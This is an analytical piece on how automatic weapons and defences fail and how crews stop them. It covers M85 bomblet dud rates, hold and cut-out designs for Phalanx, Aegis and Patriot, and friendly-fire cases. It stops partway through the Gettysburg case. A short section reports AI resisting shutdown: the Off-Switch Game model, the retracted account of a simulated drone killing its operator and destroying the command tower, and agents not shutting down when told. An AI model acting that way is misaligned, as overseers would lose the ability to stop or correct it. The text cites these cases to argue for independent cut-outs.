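Weapons that no operator can reach are much older than drones. A drifting mine, or a torpedo that has missed its target, can still sink a ship after the people who launched it have lost control of it. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 dealt with both. Later in the century, states negotiated Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers land mines and combines self-destruct with self-deactivation as a backup.

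A backup looks very effective on paper. Suppose 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, and a separate mechanism that should deactivate them fails 1 per cent of the time. The chance that a mine stays live is:

P(stays live) = P(self-destruct fails) × P(backup fails, given that self-destruct has failed)

If the two failures are independent, the second figure is 1 per cent, and two fairly ordinary mechanisms together fail in only one mine in 1,000 (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001).

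The result is much worse if the failures share a cause. Both mechanisms might contain parts from the same faulty batch, or a hard landing might crush both. Let *c* be the share of self-destruct failures whose cause also disables the backup. The formula becomes:

P(stays live) = 0.10 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01]

| Share of failures with a common cause (*c*) | Live mines left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
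| None | 10 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 20% | 208 |
| All | 1,000 |

Even when only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the number of live mines doubles. If 20 per cent do, making the backup ten times as reliable would reduce the number of live mines only from 208 to 201, because nearly all of the remaining failures disable both mechanisms. Designers would do better to separate the two, for example by giving them different power supplies and triggers.

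A manufacturer that tests each mechanism separately and multiplies the results will not find this problem. To find it, the manufacturer has to test complete munitions in conditions close to actual use.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli bomblet, became the best-known test of whether a backup can make such a weapon safe. A shell or rocket scatters many of these cluster munitions over an area. Those that fail to explode remain on the ground as duds and can kill people years later.

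According to an Inter Press Service story carried by Common Dreams (2007), the M85 bomblet looks like a miniature tin can with a white ribbon on top that spins in the air to arm it. Older versions have a single fuze. The newer version has a second one, which should detonate the bomblet automatically if the first fails. The manufacturers claimed a failure rate of under 1 per cent, and countries such as Britain used this figure to justify keeping the weapon.

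Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) examined how the M85 bomblet performed in combat in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. Colin King, a bomb disposal expert, worked on the study with a scientist from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a policy adviser from Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines. With help from the Norwegian armed forces, they also examined the limits of the tests behind the manufacturers' claimed failure rate. They concluded that the failure rate in combat was probably around 10 per cent, at least ten times the claimed rate.

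Any field estimate of this kind is uncertain because an investigator has to know both how many duds there are and how many bomblets fell. Investigators usually calculate the second number from the number of shells. According to Human Rights Watch, the two types of artillery shell that deliver the M85 hold 49 and 63 bomblets. If ten 49-bomblet shells landed in a field and searchers found 49 duds, the failure rate would be 10 per cent. The true rate would be higher if the searchers had missed some duds, and about 9 per cent if they had found them all but an eleventh shell had also landed there.

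In a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, researchers from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment accept that the rate could be higher or lower than their estimate, but find it very difficult to support a figure as low as 1 per cent. Inter Press Service reported that independent studies in real conditions had found rates of 5 to 10 per cent, and quoted an expert in Lebanon who put the average there at no less than 6 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid campaigned against cluster munitions, so it had an interest in a high figure, while the manufacturers had an interest in a low one. But one of the study's three authors came from a military research institute, and even the lowest of these field estimates is several times the manufacturers' figure.

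The results also suggest that the backup often failed when the first fuze did. The M85 developed out of American designs that included the M77, which has no such backup and has a reported failure rate of 5 to 23 per cent in tests. If the M85's first fuze failed 23 per cent of the time, matching the worst of those results, the backup must have failed in about 43 per cent of those cases to leave 10 per cent of all bomblets as duds (0.10 / 0.23). If the first fuze failed less often, the backup must have failed in a larger share of cases. This comparison is rough, because the M77 figures come from tests and the M85's first fuze may have done worse in combat.

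A single fault that disables both fuzes could explain such a poor result. If the ribbon does not spin properly, the bomblet may never arm, and a second fuze that depends on the same arming step would fail too. Age may also have contributed. Norwegian tests in 2006 produced a failure rate of about 1 per cent, but the bomblets tested were six or seven years younger than the Israeli stock used in Lebanon.

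Defenders of the M85 also argued that a dud that never armed is harmless and should not count. The Norwegians tested this by putting unarmed duds from their trial firings into concrete mixers, to imitate rough handling and transport. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 19.4 per cent of the M85 duds exploded, as did 35 per cent of the duds of a German type. A concrete mixer is rougher than most of what happens to a dud in a field, but the testers also found that one light hammer blow could be enough to arm a bomblet. An unarmed dud can therefore still endanger a farmer or a child who picks it up.

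A low failure rate can also leave many duds if an army uses enough bomblets. British forces fired about 2,000 shells containing roughly 100,000 M85s at Basra in Iraq in 2003. That would leave 1,000 duds at a failure rate of 1 per cent, or 10,000 at the rate estimated for Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate among all the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 would still have left about 40,000 duds. It adds that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make duds less predictable, and so more dangerous to clear.

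The study informed the negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the negotiators decided that a self-destruct mechanism was not enough to exempt a bomblet from the ban. Some states are now pulling back from disarmament treaties. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the convention, and Norwegian People's Aid has relaunched the study at a meeting of the convention's members in Geneva.

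### From fuzes to software

The M85 only had to explode on landing or soon afterwards, and its makers could test it in large numbers. It still failed about 10 per cent of the time in combat, roughly ten times the rate they had claimed. This is a good reason to distrust any failure rate for a time-out or a geographic boundary that comes only from the manufacturer's own tests. It does not mean that such limits also fail 10 per cent of the time, because software fails differently from a fuze.

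Fuze failures tend to be scattered. If 1,000 munitions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten will fail. Software is identical in every munition, so the same conditions can trigger the same error in all of them. Suppose a fault in the boundary code appears only in conditions that occur on one day in a hundred. Every munition stays inside the boundary on the other 99 days, but all 1,000 may cross it on that day. The average failure rate is still 1 per cent, but the worst day has 1,000 failures instead of about ten, and a test on any other day would not reveal the fault.

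Testing for rare failures also takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Engineers can easily run that many in a simulation, but the result is only as good as the simulation. A software update can also introduce new faults, so the Department of Defense requires appropriate new tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work.

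A clear advantage of software is that engineers can correct a fault in every munition still in storage, though they cannot fix a bomblet lying in a field. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, the Department of Defense requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming does not help with a munition that is already in the air and out of contact.

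The consequences of a failure also differ. A bomblet whose self-destruct has failed stays where it is until someone disturbs it, whereas a loitering munition whose time-out has failed can keep searching for targets until it runs out of fuel and comes down as an unexploded weapon.

Designers can back up the software with hardware. A separate timer with its own battery could disable the warhead after 30 minutes even if the main computer had crashed or lost track of its position. The timer must not take its time from that computer, or one fault could disable both. It is also fairly easy to test, because it only has to count to 30 minutes and break a circuit. However, it cannot detect that the munition has crossed a boundary or chosen the wrong vehicle, so it would not prevent a mistaken attack before the 30 minutes are up.

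## How is an automatic defence mode held or shut down?

A crew can restrain an automatic defence mode in several ways, from blocking fire in one direction to cutting the power. The milder measures keep more of the defence working, but most of them rely on the same software that may be at fault. No measure can recall a missile after launch.

### The modes and controls of four systems

Phalanx, the close-in gun on warships, has two main modes. According to the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2003), a training manual, the gun's computer in automatic mode identifies a threat, fires at it and assesses whether the fire has destroyed it. In manual mode the computer still identifies the threat and gives a "recommend fire" indication, but the operator fires the gun, from either a local control panel or a remote one in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the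 ship's weapons. A manual override lets the operator stop engaging a target.

Phalanx fires so quickly that even a short delay in stopping it uses many more rounds. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, lists a top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. At 75 rounds a second, continuous fire would empty the magazine in about 21 seconds. If an operator takes two seconds to stop the gun, it can fire another 150 rounds.

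Aegis works from preset rules. In the normal sequence, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, operators select a weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the point of interception. *Fire Control Systems*, a U.S. Navy training text, explains that operators can also write "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A hypothetical statement could make the system engage any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. With suitable statements in force, Aegis can react to a heavy air attack fully automatically.

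An operator can therefore restrain Aegis by narrowing or withdrawing a statement. This is more precise than an on/off switch, but the operator must know which statement is causing the problem. If two statements cover the same aircraft, withdrawing one may have no effect.

Patriot has separate settings for identifying objects and for firing at them. The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual describes automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement, and automatic and manual modes for identification. A crew uneasy about automatic fire might switch engagement to semi-automatic, so that a person approves each shot, but leave identification on automatic. The operator would then be approving shots at objects the computer had already classified as hostile. If the crew's concern is misidentification, it also needs to change the identification mode. The manual is almost 40 years old and Patriot's software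 has changed since, so the labels on today's consoles may differ.

Vehicle protection systems raise a different problem, because friendly soldiers often stand next to the vehicle. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018) warns that any active protection may endanger infantry near the tank. Trophy's manufacturer, Rafael, told Breaking Defense that the risk of harm to people nearby is below 1 per cent, and that Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks fitted with it. Those are the company's own claims, and the M85 is a good reason to want independent figures. The *Trophy datasheet* also advertises user-defined safety zones for friendly troops.

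US soldiers asked for a similar control on Iron Fist, an Israeli system that the Army was testing on its Bradley fighting vehicle. *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes a September 2022 trial in which senior non-commissioned officers suggested improvements. They wanted the commander to be able to put selected protection zones on standby while soldiers got in or out. DOT&E recommended that the Army consider their suggestions. Standby would protect soldiers at the ramp from their own vehicle's countermeasures, but that side would have no defence against rockets while they were outside the armour.

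### Six ways to restrain the system

Few systems are likely to offer every measure in the table, and names vary between armed forces.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost to a unit under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No-fire sector | Shots in a chosen direction or area | A gap that an attacker can use |
| Protected track | Shots at one chosen object | No defence against that object if the crew has misjudged it |
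| Return to human approval | Shots that nobody has approved | Several seconds per target |
| Hold fire | All new shots, if the software obeys | No fire from this weapon until the crew releases it |
| Firing cut-out | All new shots, whatever the software orders | As for hold fire, plus the time to reconnect |
| Power off | All new shots, and the weapon's radar | Loss of the radar picture, plus the time to restart |

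A 30-degree no-fire sector prevents the system from firing across one-twelfth of the horizon. This is a small loss if the sector covers a friendly airfield and the enemy is on the other side, but an enemy who discovers the gap can send every missile through it. The sector also depends on good information. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, explains that the computer compares an object's path with approved engagement zones, which draw on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. An airliner that strays from its expected route can leave the area meant to protect it.

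A protected track solves this problem because it moves with the aircraft, but the radar has to keep recognising the aircraft as the same object. If the system loses contact for a few seconds and then treats the aircraft as a new object, the protection may not carry over. Designers can make the system look for a matching earlier track before it opens a new one, but an enemy missile flying close to the protected aircraft might then inherit its protection.

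Returning to human approval weakens a defence only slightly against a single aircraft, but greatly against a volley. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, from a reference site for naval enthusiasts, reports that one version of the gun ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres. If six missiles approach together at 300 metres a second and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the sixth approval comes 30 seconds after the gun ranks them, when the last missile is about 100 metres from the ship. The gun might not hit all six even in automatic mode, but requiring approval would leave it almost no time to fire at the sixth.

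Bode and Watts argue that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, a requirement for approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit. They therefore doubt that the approval step always means much.

Hold fire keeps the radar and the tracking computer running, so the crew can resume quickly. But a four-second hold while a missile crosses the last 3,600 metres would use up a third of the gun's firing time. Other defences can partly make up for this. The U.S. Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which in automatic mode can fire weapons, jam an incoming missile's electronics, and release decoys or clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. If the crew can hold the guns and missiles while the jamming and decoys continue, the ship keeps some protection without the risk of shooting down an airliner.

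A firing cut-out breaks the connection between the computer and the gun or launcher. The U.S. Navy's *Gunnery Officer* describes one older American naval gun system with a control at the operator's console that enabled or disabled the firing circuits. With the circuits disabled, the computer could go on calculating a shot, but the order to fire would not reach the gun.

Cutting the power is the crudest measure. It also turns off the system's radar, so a crew that relies on it cannot check whether the aircraft they were worried about has turned away, or easily tell whether something worse is following it.

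### Removing the firing parts

The US Navy has used physical measures of this kind in peacetime. Its training slides from the 1990s describe "weapon postures", which specify how close each weapon is to being able to fire. The Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose* states that the aim is to prevent accidental firings and traces the guidance to an incident involving the USS Saratoga.

Under *Weapon Posture 3*, the most restrictive, the crew removes the mechanical or electrical firing devices, the captain keeps them, and the ammunition stays locked up. Getting the weapon ready again may take several hours. In *Weapon Posture 2*, people authorised by the command hold the firing devices, and the crew can install them within minutes. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices are in place and the captain may allow automatic tracking and engagement. According to the instructor's notes, an operator still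 has to act before any weapon can fire. The U.S. Navy's *Ship Systems Configuration* also includes a "tactical" setting for heightened states of readiness.

Removing a part is about as reliable as a stop can get, since no software fault can put it back. But putting a ship in posture 3 in effect means deciding hours in advance that nobody will attack it. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Postures & ROE* acknowledges that the postures may impede a ship's ability to defend itself, but calls them a prudent step in most operating environments. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon System Postures* adds that the restrictions are largely for peacetime and that ships will probably drop them in response to a heightened alert.

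According to the slides, the fleet had more than 15 major weapons-related accidents or incidents after the postures came into effect. One can't conclude much about how well the postures worked without knowing how many of these involved a weapon in the correct posture, or how many others the postures prevented.

### What a shutdown leaves running

An interceptor such as the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range ship defence weapon, would keep flying after a shutdown. It is fire-and-forget and has no self-destruct capability, according to the Navy's *Fire Controlman* manual.

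The SM-2 missile on Aegis ships is different because one of the ship's radars has to illuminate the target during the last part of the flight. Turning off that radar should leave the missile without guidance, though it would still come down somewhere. If a crew can destroy an interceptor by remote command but cuts the power first, it may lose the transmitter it needs to send the command.

Other weapons on the same ship may also keep operating when the crew holds Aegis. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy designed Phalanx as a standalone defence and deployed it before Aegis was fully operational. This independence is valuable when battle damage disables the main system, but it also means that a crew cannot assume a hold on Aegis will stop the Phalanx gun.

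On land, the problem can extend across a whole network. Bode and Watts describe air defence systems as nodes in a wider structure, in which a battery may receive targeting data from radars elsewhere. Suppose one battery wrongly labels an aircraft hostile and shares the label. Its crew notices the mistake and shuts the battery down, but a second battery 20 km away still lists the aircraft as hostile. To protect the aircraft, the first crew must also send out a correction, which requires working communications.

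Queued engagements are easy to overlook. A system that ranks several threats may have chosen its next targets before the operator orders a hold. Designers have to decide whether the hold deletes this queue or pauses it. If it pauses the queue, the gun may fire at the next target as soon as someone releases the hold, even if the situation has changed. If it deletes the queue, the system has to assess every target again, which could take up valuable seconds during a real attack. A sensible compromise would keep the tracking data but cancel the decisions to fire.

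The crew also needs to know that the stop has worked. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists monitoring and deactivation as two critical functions of an interface. She also quotes the US requirement for "traceable feedback on system status". A "hold fire" light wired to the firing circuit gives stronger feedback than one that only shows someone pressed the button. If there are two control panels, the designers must also decide which one prevails when their settings conflict. It is safer to let either panel impose a hold and require both to release it.

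### A stop that does not depend on the software

If a computer has frozen or is following a faulty rule, a stop command that passes through it may not work. Engineers therefore prefer a separate channel, such as a switch in the firing circuit that works whatever the computer does. The switch should sit at the last point that every order to fire must pass, because shutting down equipment earlier in the chain may not stop the firing. According to the Navy, Aegis has built-in tests that look for failed equipment, and the system then reconfigures itself with backups to keep working. If a crew turned off one computer in a system like that, another might take over.

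The switch also needs to fail safely, so the firing circuit should work only while the switch actively holds it closed. If a cable breaks or the switch loses power, the circuit opens and the gun can't fire. If the switch instead had to send a signal to stop the gun, a broken cable would make the stop button useless, and nobody would know until they pressed it.

Even a well-designed switch can develop a hidden fault, such as contacts that have welded together. Regular tests limit how long the fault stays hidden. If *T* is the time between tests and *M* the average time before a fault appears, then the share of time for which the stop is out of order without anyone knowing is roughly:

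*T* / (2 × *M*)

Suppose the stop develops a fault once every five years on average. If it were tested once a year, it would be out of order about 10 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to under 1 per cent. Each test briefly takes the weapon out of action, so crews have a reason to postpone it when they feel threatened.

Factories have long used these principles. International machinery standards such as ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 require an emergency stop to override other functions and to remove power from the dangerous parts, either at once or after a controlled halt. The machine must then stay stopped until someone releases the button and restarts it with a separate action.

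Phalanx differs from a factory press, which is usually safe once it stops. Stopping Phalanx makes the gun safe, but an approaching missile will continue towards the ship. For the crew, a broken cable that disables the gun could be as deadly as a stop button that fails. The designer therefore has to limit both kinds of failure, and measures against one can make the other worse.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose each cut-out switch has a 1 per cent chance of failing to open when the crew needs it to, and a 1 per cent chance of being open by mistake when the ship needs to fire. If the designer puts two switches in a row, either one can break the circuit. The designer can also use three switches and have the circuit open only if at least two of them open.

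| Arrangement | Stop fails when needed | Gun disabled by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two in a row | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Two out of three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Putting two in series makes the stop a hundred times more reliable but doubles the chance that the gun won't fire when a missile arrives. Voting improves both figures but needs more parts. These figures are invented and assume independent failures. A shared cause of failure, such as seawater in the cabinet, would make the real results worse, as with the M85's two fuzes.

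The right balance depends on what the weapon protects and what else is nearby. In busy peacetime waters, a warship's crew has good reason to accept a gun that is sometimes disabled by accident. During a missile attack, the same crew might reasonably prefer a cut-out that opens only by deliberate action, even though a broken cable would then go unnoticed.

### When the software has a goal

Conventional automatic defences follow rules and have no incentive to stay switched on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) examines whether a system that pursues a goal might have a reason to resist being stopped. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that the action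 is worth +10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person blocks the bad action and the average rises to 8, so the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. This incentive disappears if the robot is certain of its estimate, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person judges wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2. The basic model also leaves out any harm caused by delay, so it is a poor fit for a defence that has ten seconds to hit a missile.

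In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that scored points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for calling off attacks and, after learning not to do that, destroyed the tower that carried the operator's commands. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He said the Air Force had run no such test, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

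Researchers have found that AI agents sometimes do not shut down when instructed to. This strengthens the case for a cut-out in the firing circuit, which works even if the software does not respond to a shutdown command. The software must also be unable to close the circuit again, for example by operating a maintenance function.

### Switching the automatic mode back on

Stopping and restarting need different rules, because a needless stop and a premature restart do different kinds of harm. Naval gunfire offers a simple model. According to SIMCT's *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a manual for a training simulator, anyone who sees an unsafe situation can order "check firing", and the ship stops firing immediately. Only the person who gave the order can cancel it, so the person who saw the danger has to be satisfied that it has passed.

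This rule would be awkward for an automatic defence under attack if the person who ordered the stop were wounded or out of contact, so somebody else needs the authority to restore the mode. On American warships, the obvious candidate is the tactical action officer, who represents the captain in using the ship's weapons. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, the captain designates these officers in writing and usually authorises them to release weapons. A workable rule might let anyone on watch order a hold but let only this officer end it, after hearing from whoever ordered it if possible.

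The officer also needs evidence, and the right evidence depends on why the crew stopped the system. If a component failed, a repair and a successful test may be enough. If the system worked as designed and still fired at a friendly aircraft, its targeting rule will match the next similar aircraft too, even if the system passes a self-test. The officer would need to know what the aircraft was and why it matched the rule. The crew could then restore the automatic mode with a narrower rule, or with a no-fire sector around the friendly aircraft's route.

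Software can also reduce and restore its own permission to fire. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, imagines a weapon that rightly restricts itself when jamming spoils its data, then regains full permission after a single clean signal. An enemy could exploit this by switching the jamming on and off. He argues that a system should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". It should lose permission at the first serious failure, and regain it only after good data has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. Permission should also lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires.

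Oktenli acknowledges that an enemy could jam continuously to keep the weapon restricted. He replies that leaving it with full permission would only convert "uncertainty into permission", and that a restricted weapon can still track targets and pass on data. This is a good answer for a loitering munition near a town, which can wait, but it is less convincing for a gun that is a ship's last defence against a missile. If the rule requires ten seconds of clean data, a jammer that interferes briefly every nine seconds could keep the automatic mode off indefinitely.

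Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a saturation attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians. One option for the ship is to let an officer restore the automatic mode at once, on weaker evidence, but only for a narrow sector and a few minutes. The system would then return to human approval unless the officer renewed the permission.

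## What has gone wrong with automatic defences in practice?

In the best-documented accidents with air defences, the crew could have held fire or cancelled the shot, but nobody realised in time that they should. The automatic mode was not always on, and in several of the cases that people cite as warnings about automatic fire, a person approved the shot based on a display that was wrong or that the crew had misread.

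### The British Tornado, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries protected coalition forces from Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

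Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired at what its crew took for one of these missiles. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator authorised the engagement. The official summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), also states that the crew launched the missile. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that its computer launched the missile.

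The Patriot battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew did not know about it.

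A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have it loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing code may have made no difference, because a power failure in the Tornado could have prevented it from sending either the encrypted or the unencrypted reply.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules for self-defence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. As a result, they had poor information about the other aircraft in the area.

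Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. Patriot operators can also abort their own missiles in flight, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), but this crew had no reason to do so while they believed the symbol on the screen.

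The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Besides the classification criteria, the training and the transponder, the inquiry criticised the return route, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

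A day or two after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody died. The Register (2004) carried a reporter's account of another close call, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post and shouted "Don't shoot!"

### The American Hornet, 2003

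After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the 1970s, says they had units switch their launchers to standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot unit working under this arrangement shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so only the standby setting kept them from firing.

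The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review about software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars' pulses could produce such a track when the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

The tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it neared its intended target. Hawley believes it found no missile and homed in on the Hornet instead, but Scharre writes that Army investigators could not establish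 why it homed in on the aircraft.

US Central Command gave a different account. Its summary, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, states that a battery mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile and reported this to a coordination centre, which then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. If so, telling aircraft from missiles more accurately might have saved the jet. It would not have helped if Hawley is right that the system never classified the Hornet as a missile.

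Hawley describes ballistic missile engagements as too complex and too brief for people to take part in directly, though he does not say how much time is available. The director could still have stopped this one by leaving the launchers on standby or by terminating the engagement after launch.

An Army board of inquiry decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement while the interceptor was in flight, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. He believes that the launch crew were never certain they had engaged an F/A-18, and points out that they had done what the Army trained them to do. He is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, but his objection is strong. To abort, the director would have had to give up an interceptor while the display still showed an incoming ballistic missile. Few people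 would do that without strong evidence that the missile was not real.

The standby setting was a safeguard, but it paused the decision to fire without cancelling it, so releasing the hold set off the launch. A gun that keeps its queue of targets during a hold has the same weakness. It would have been safer if bringing a launcher to ready had also returned the system to human approval, so that firing required a separate order.

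### Restrictions on Patriot after the shootdowns

After the Hornet's loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The Patriot units launched no more missiles in the campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

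The Army also added more oversight of decisions to engage. It began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to check the computer's classifications. Hawley considers these changes inadequate. The Army had not made the training much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

The Defense Science Board had called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training, but it did not reject automatic operation altogether. The board said Patriot operated largely automatically in 2003 and acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. It considered the design a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and an enormous number of friendly aircraft.

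### Patriot's successes and its error rate

Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board conceded that the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had done. But without Patriot, some of the nine missiles might have killed many people.

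Including the Tornado and the Hornet, there were 11 engagements, of which two (18 per cent) were mistakes. Army investigators called this unacceptable, according to Scharre. *Machine Failing* gives a figure of 25 per cent, counting three incidents in 12 engagements. The third is the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery never fired.

Either figure is a weak guide to future performance because it is based on so few cases. For two errors in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This rate is much lower than 18 per cent because it divides the same two accidents by all coalition flights instead of by Patriot engagements.

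Both figures can be accurate because friendly aircraft so heavily outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose a computer recognises every real missile but mistakes a friendly flight for a missile once in 10,000 flights, an invented rate. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms. The share of alarms that are false would then be:

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31%

If the enemy had fired 200 missiles instead of nine, the same computer would still have raised four false alarms, but these would have been only 2 per cent of its alarms. An automatic mode with a fixed error rate is therefore much more dangerous to friendly aircraft, relative to the protection it gives, when attacks are rare.

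No reliable error rate per engagement is public, for Patriot or for automatic defences in general. Analysts would need to know how many times each system had fired in each mode and how many of those shots were mistakes, but armed forces rarely publish such details. Analysts would also have to agree on whether to count near misses such as the lock-on to the F-16.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

The deadliest of these accidents happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate much of an engagement, but in this case people decided to fire.

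The Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner might after take-off, but the crew took the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. According to *Machine Failing*, about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado.

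Official inquiries blamed the wrong report on human error, including stress and the crew's expectation of an Iranian attack. In later research, Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway suggested that Aegis might have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When the crew asked about the old number, it may already have belonged to a US Navy aircraft descending to land on a carrier. Another theory is that somebody mistook the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

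The display may have made such a mistake more likely. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued fiercely for an indicator in the 1970s. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which the Navy reviewed the requirements briefly and sailors tried the finished system when it was too late to change the basic design. The article makes a good case that the display was poor, but a better display might not have changed the minds of a crew convinced it was under attack.

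An abort command would have helped Iran Air 655 only if somebody had corrected the altitude report while the missiles were in the air. Requiring human approval would have changed nothing, since people had already approved the shot. The case weakens the claim that human approval is enough to prevent such disasters, but it does not show that automatic fire would have been safer. Aegis had the right altitude, but the airliner could still have been classified as a target under an automatic rule based on other features, such as the lack of a recognised friendly reply.

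### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just responded to American air strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles. As the carrier's jets came back to land, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two of them, both F/A-18 Super Hornets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other.

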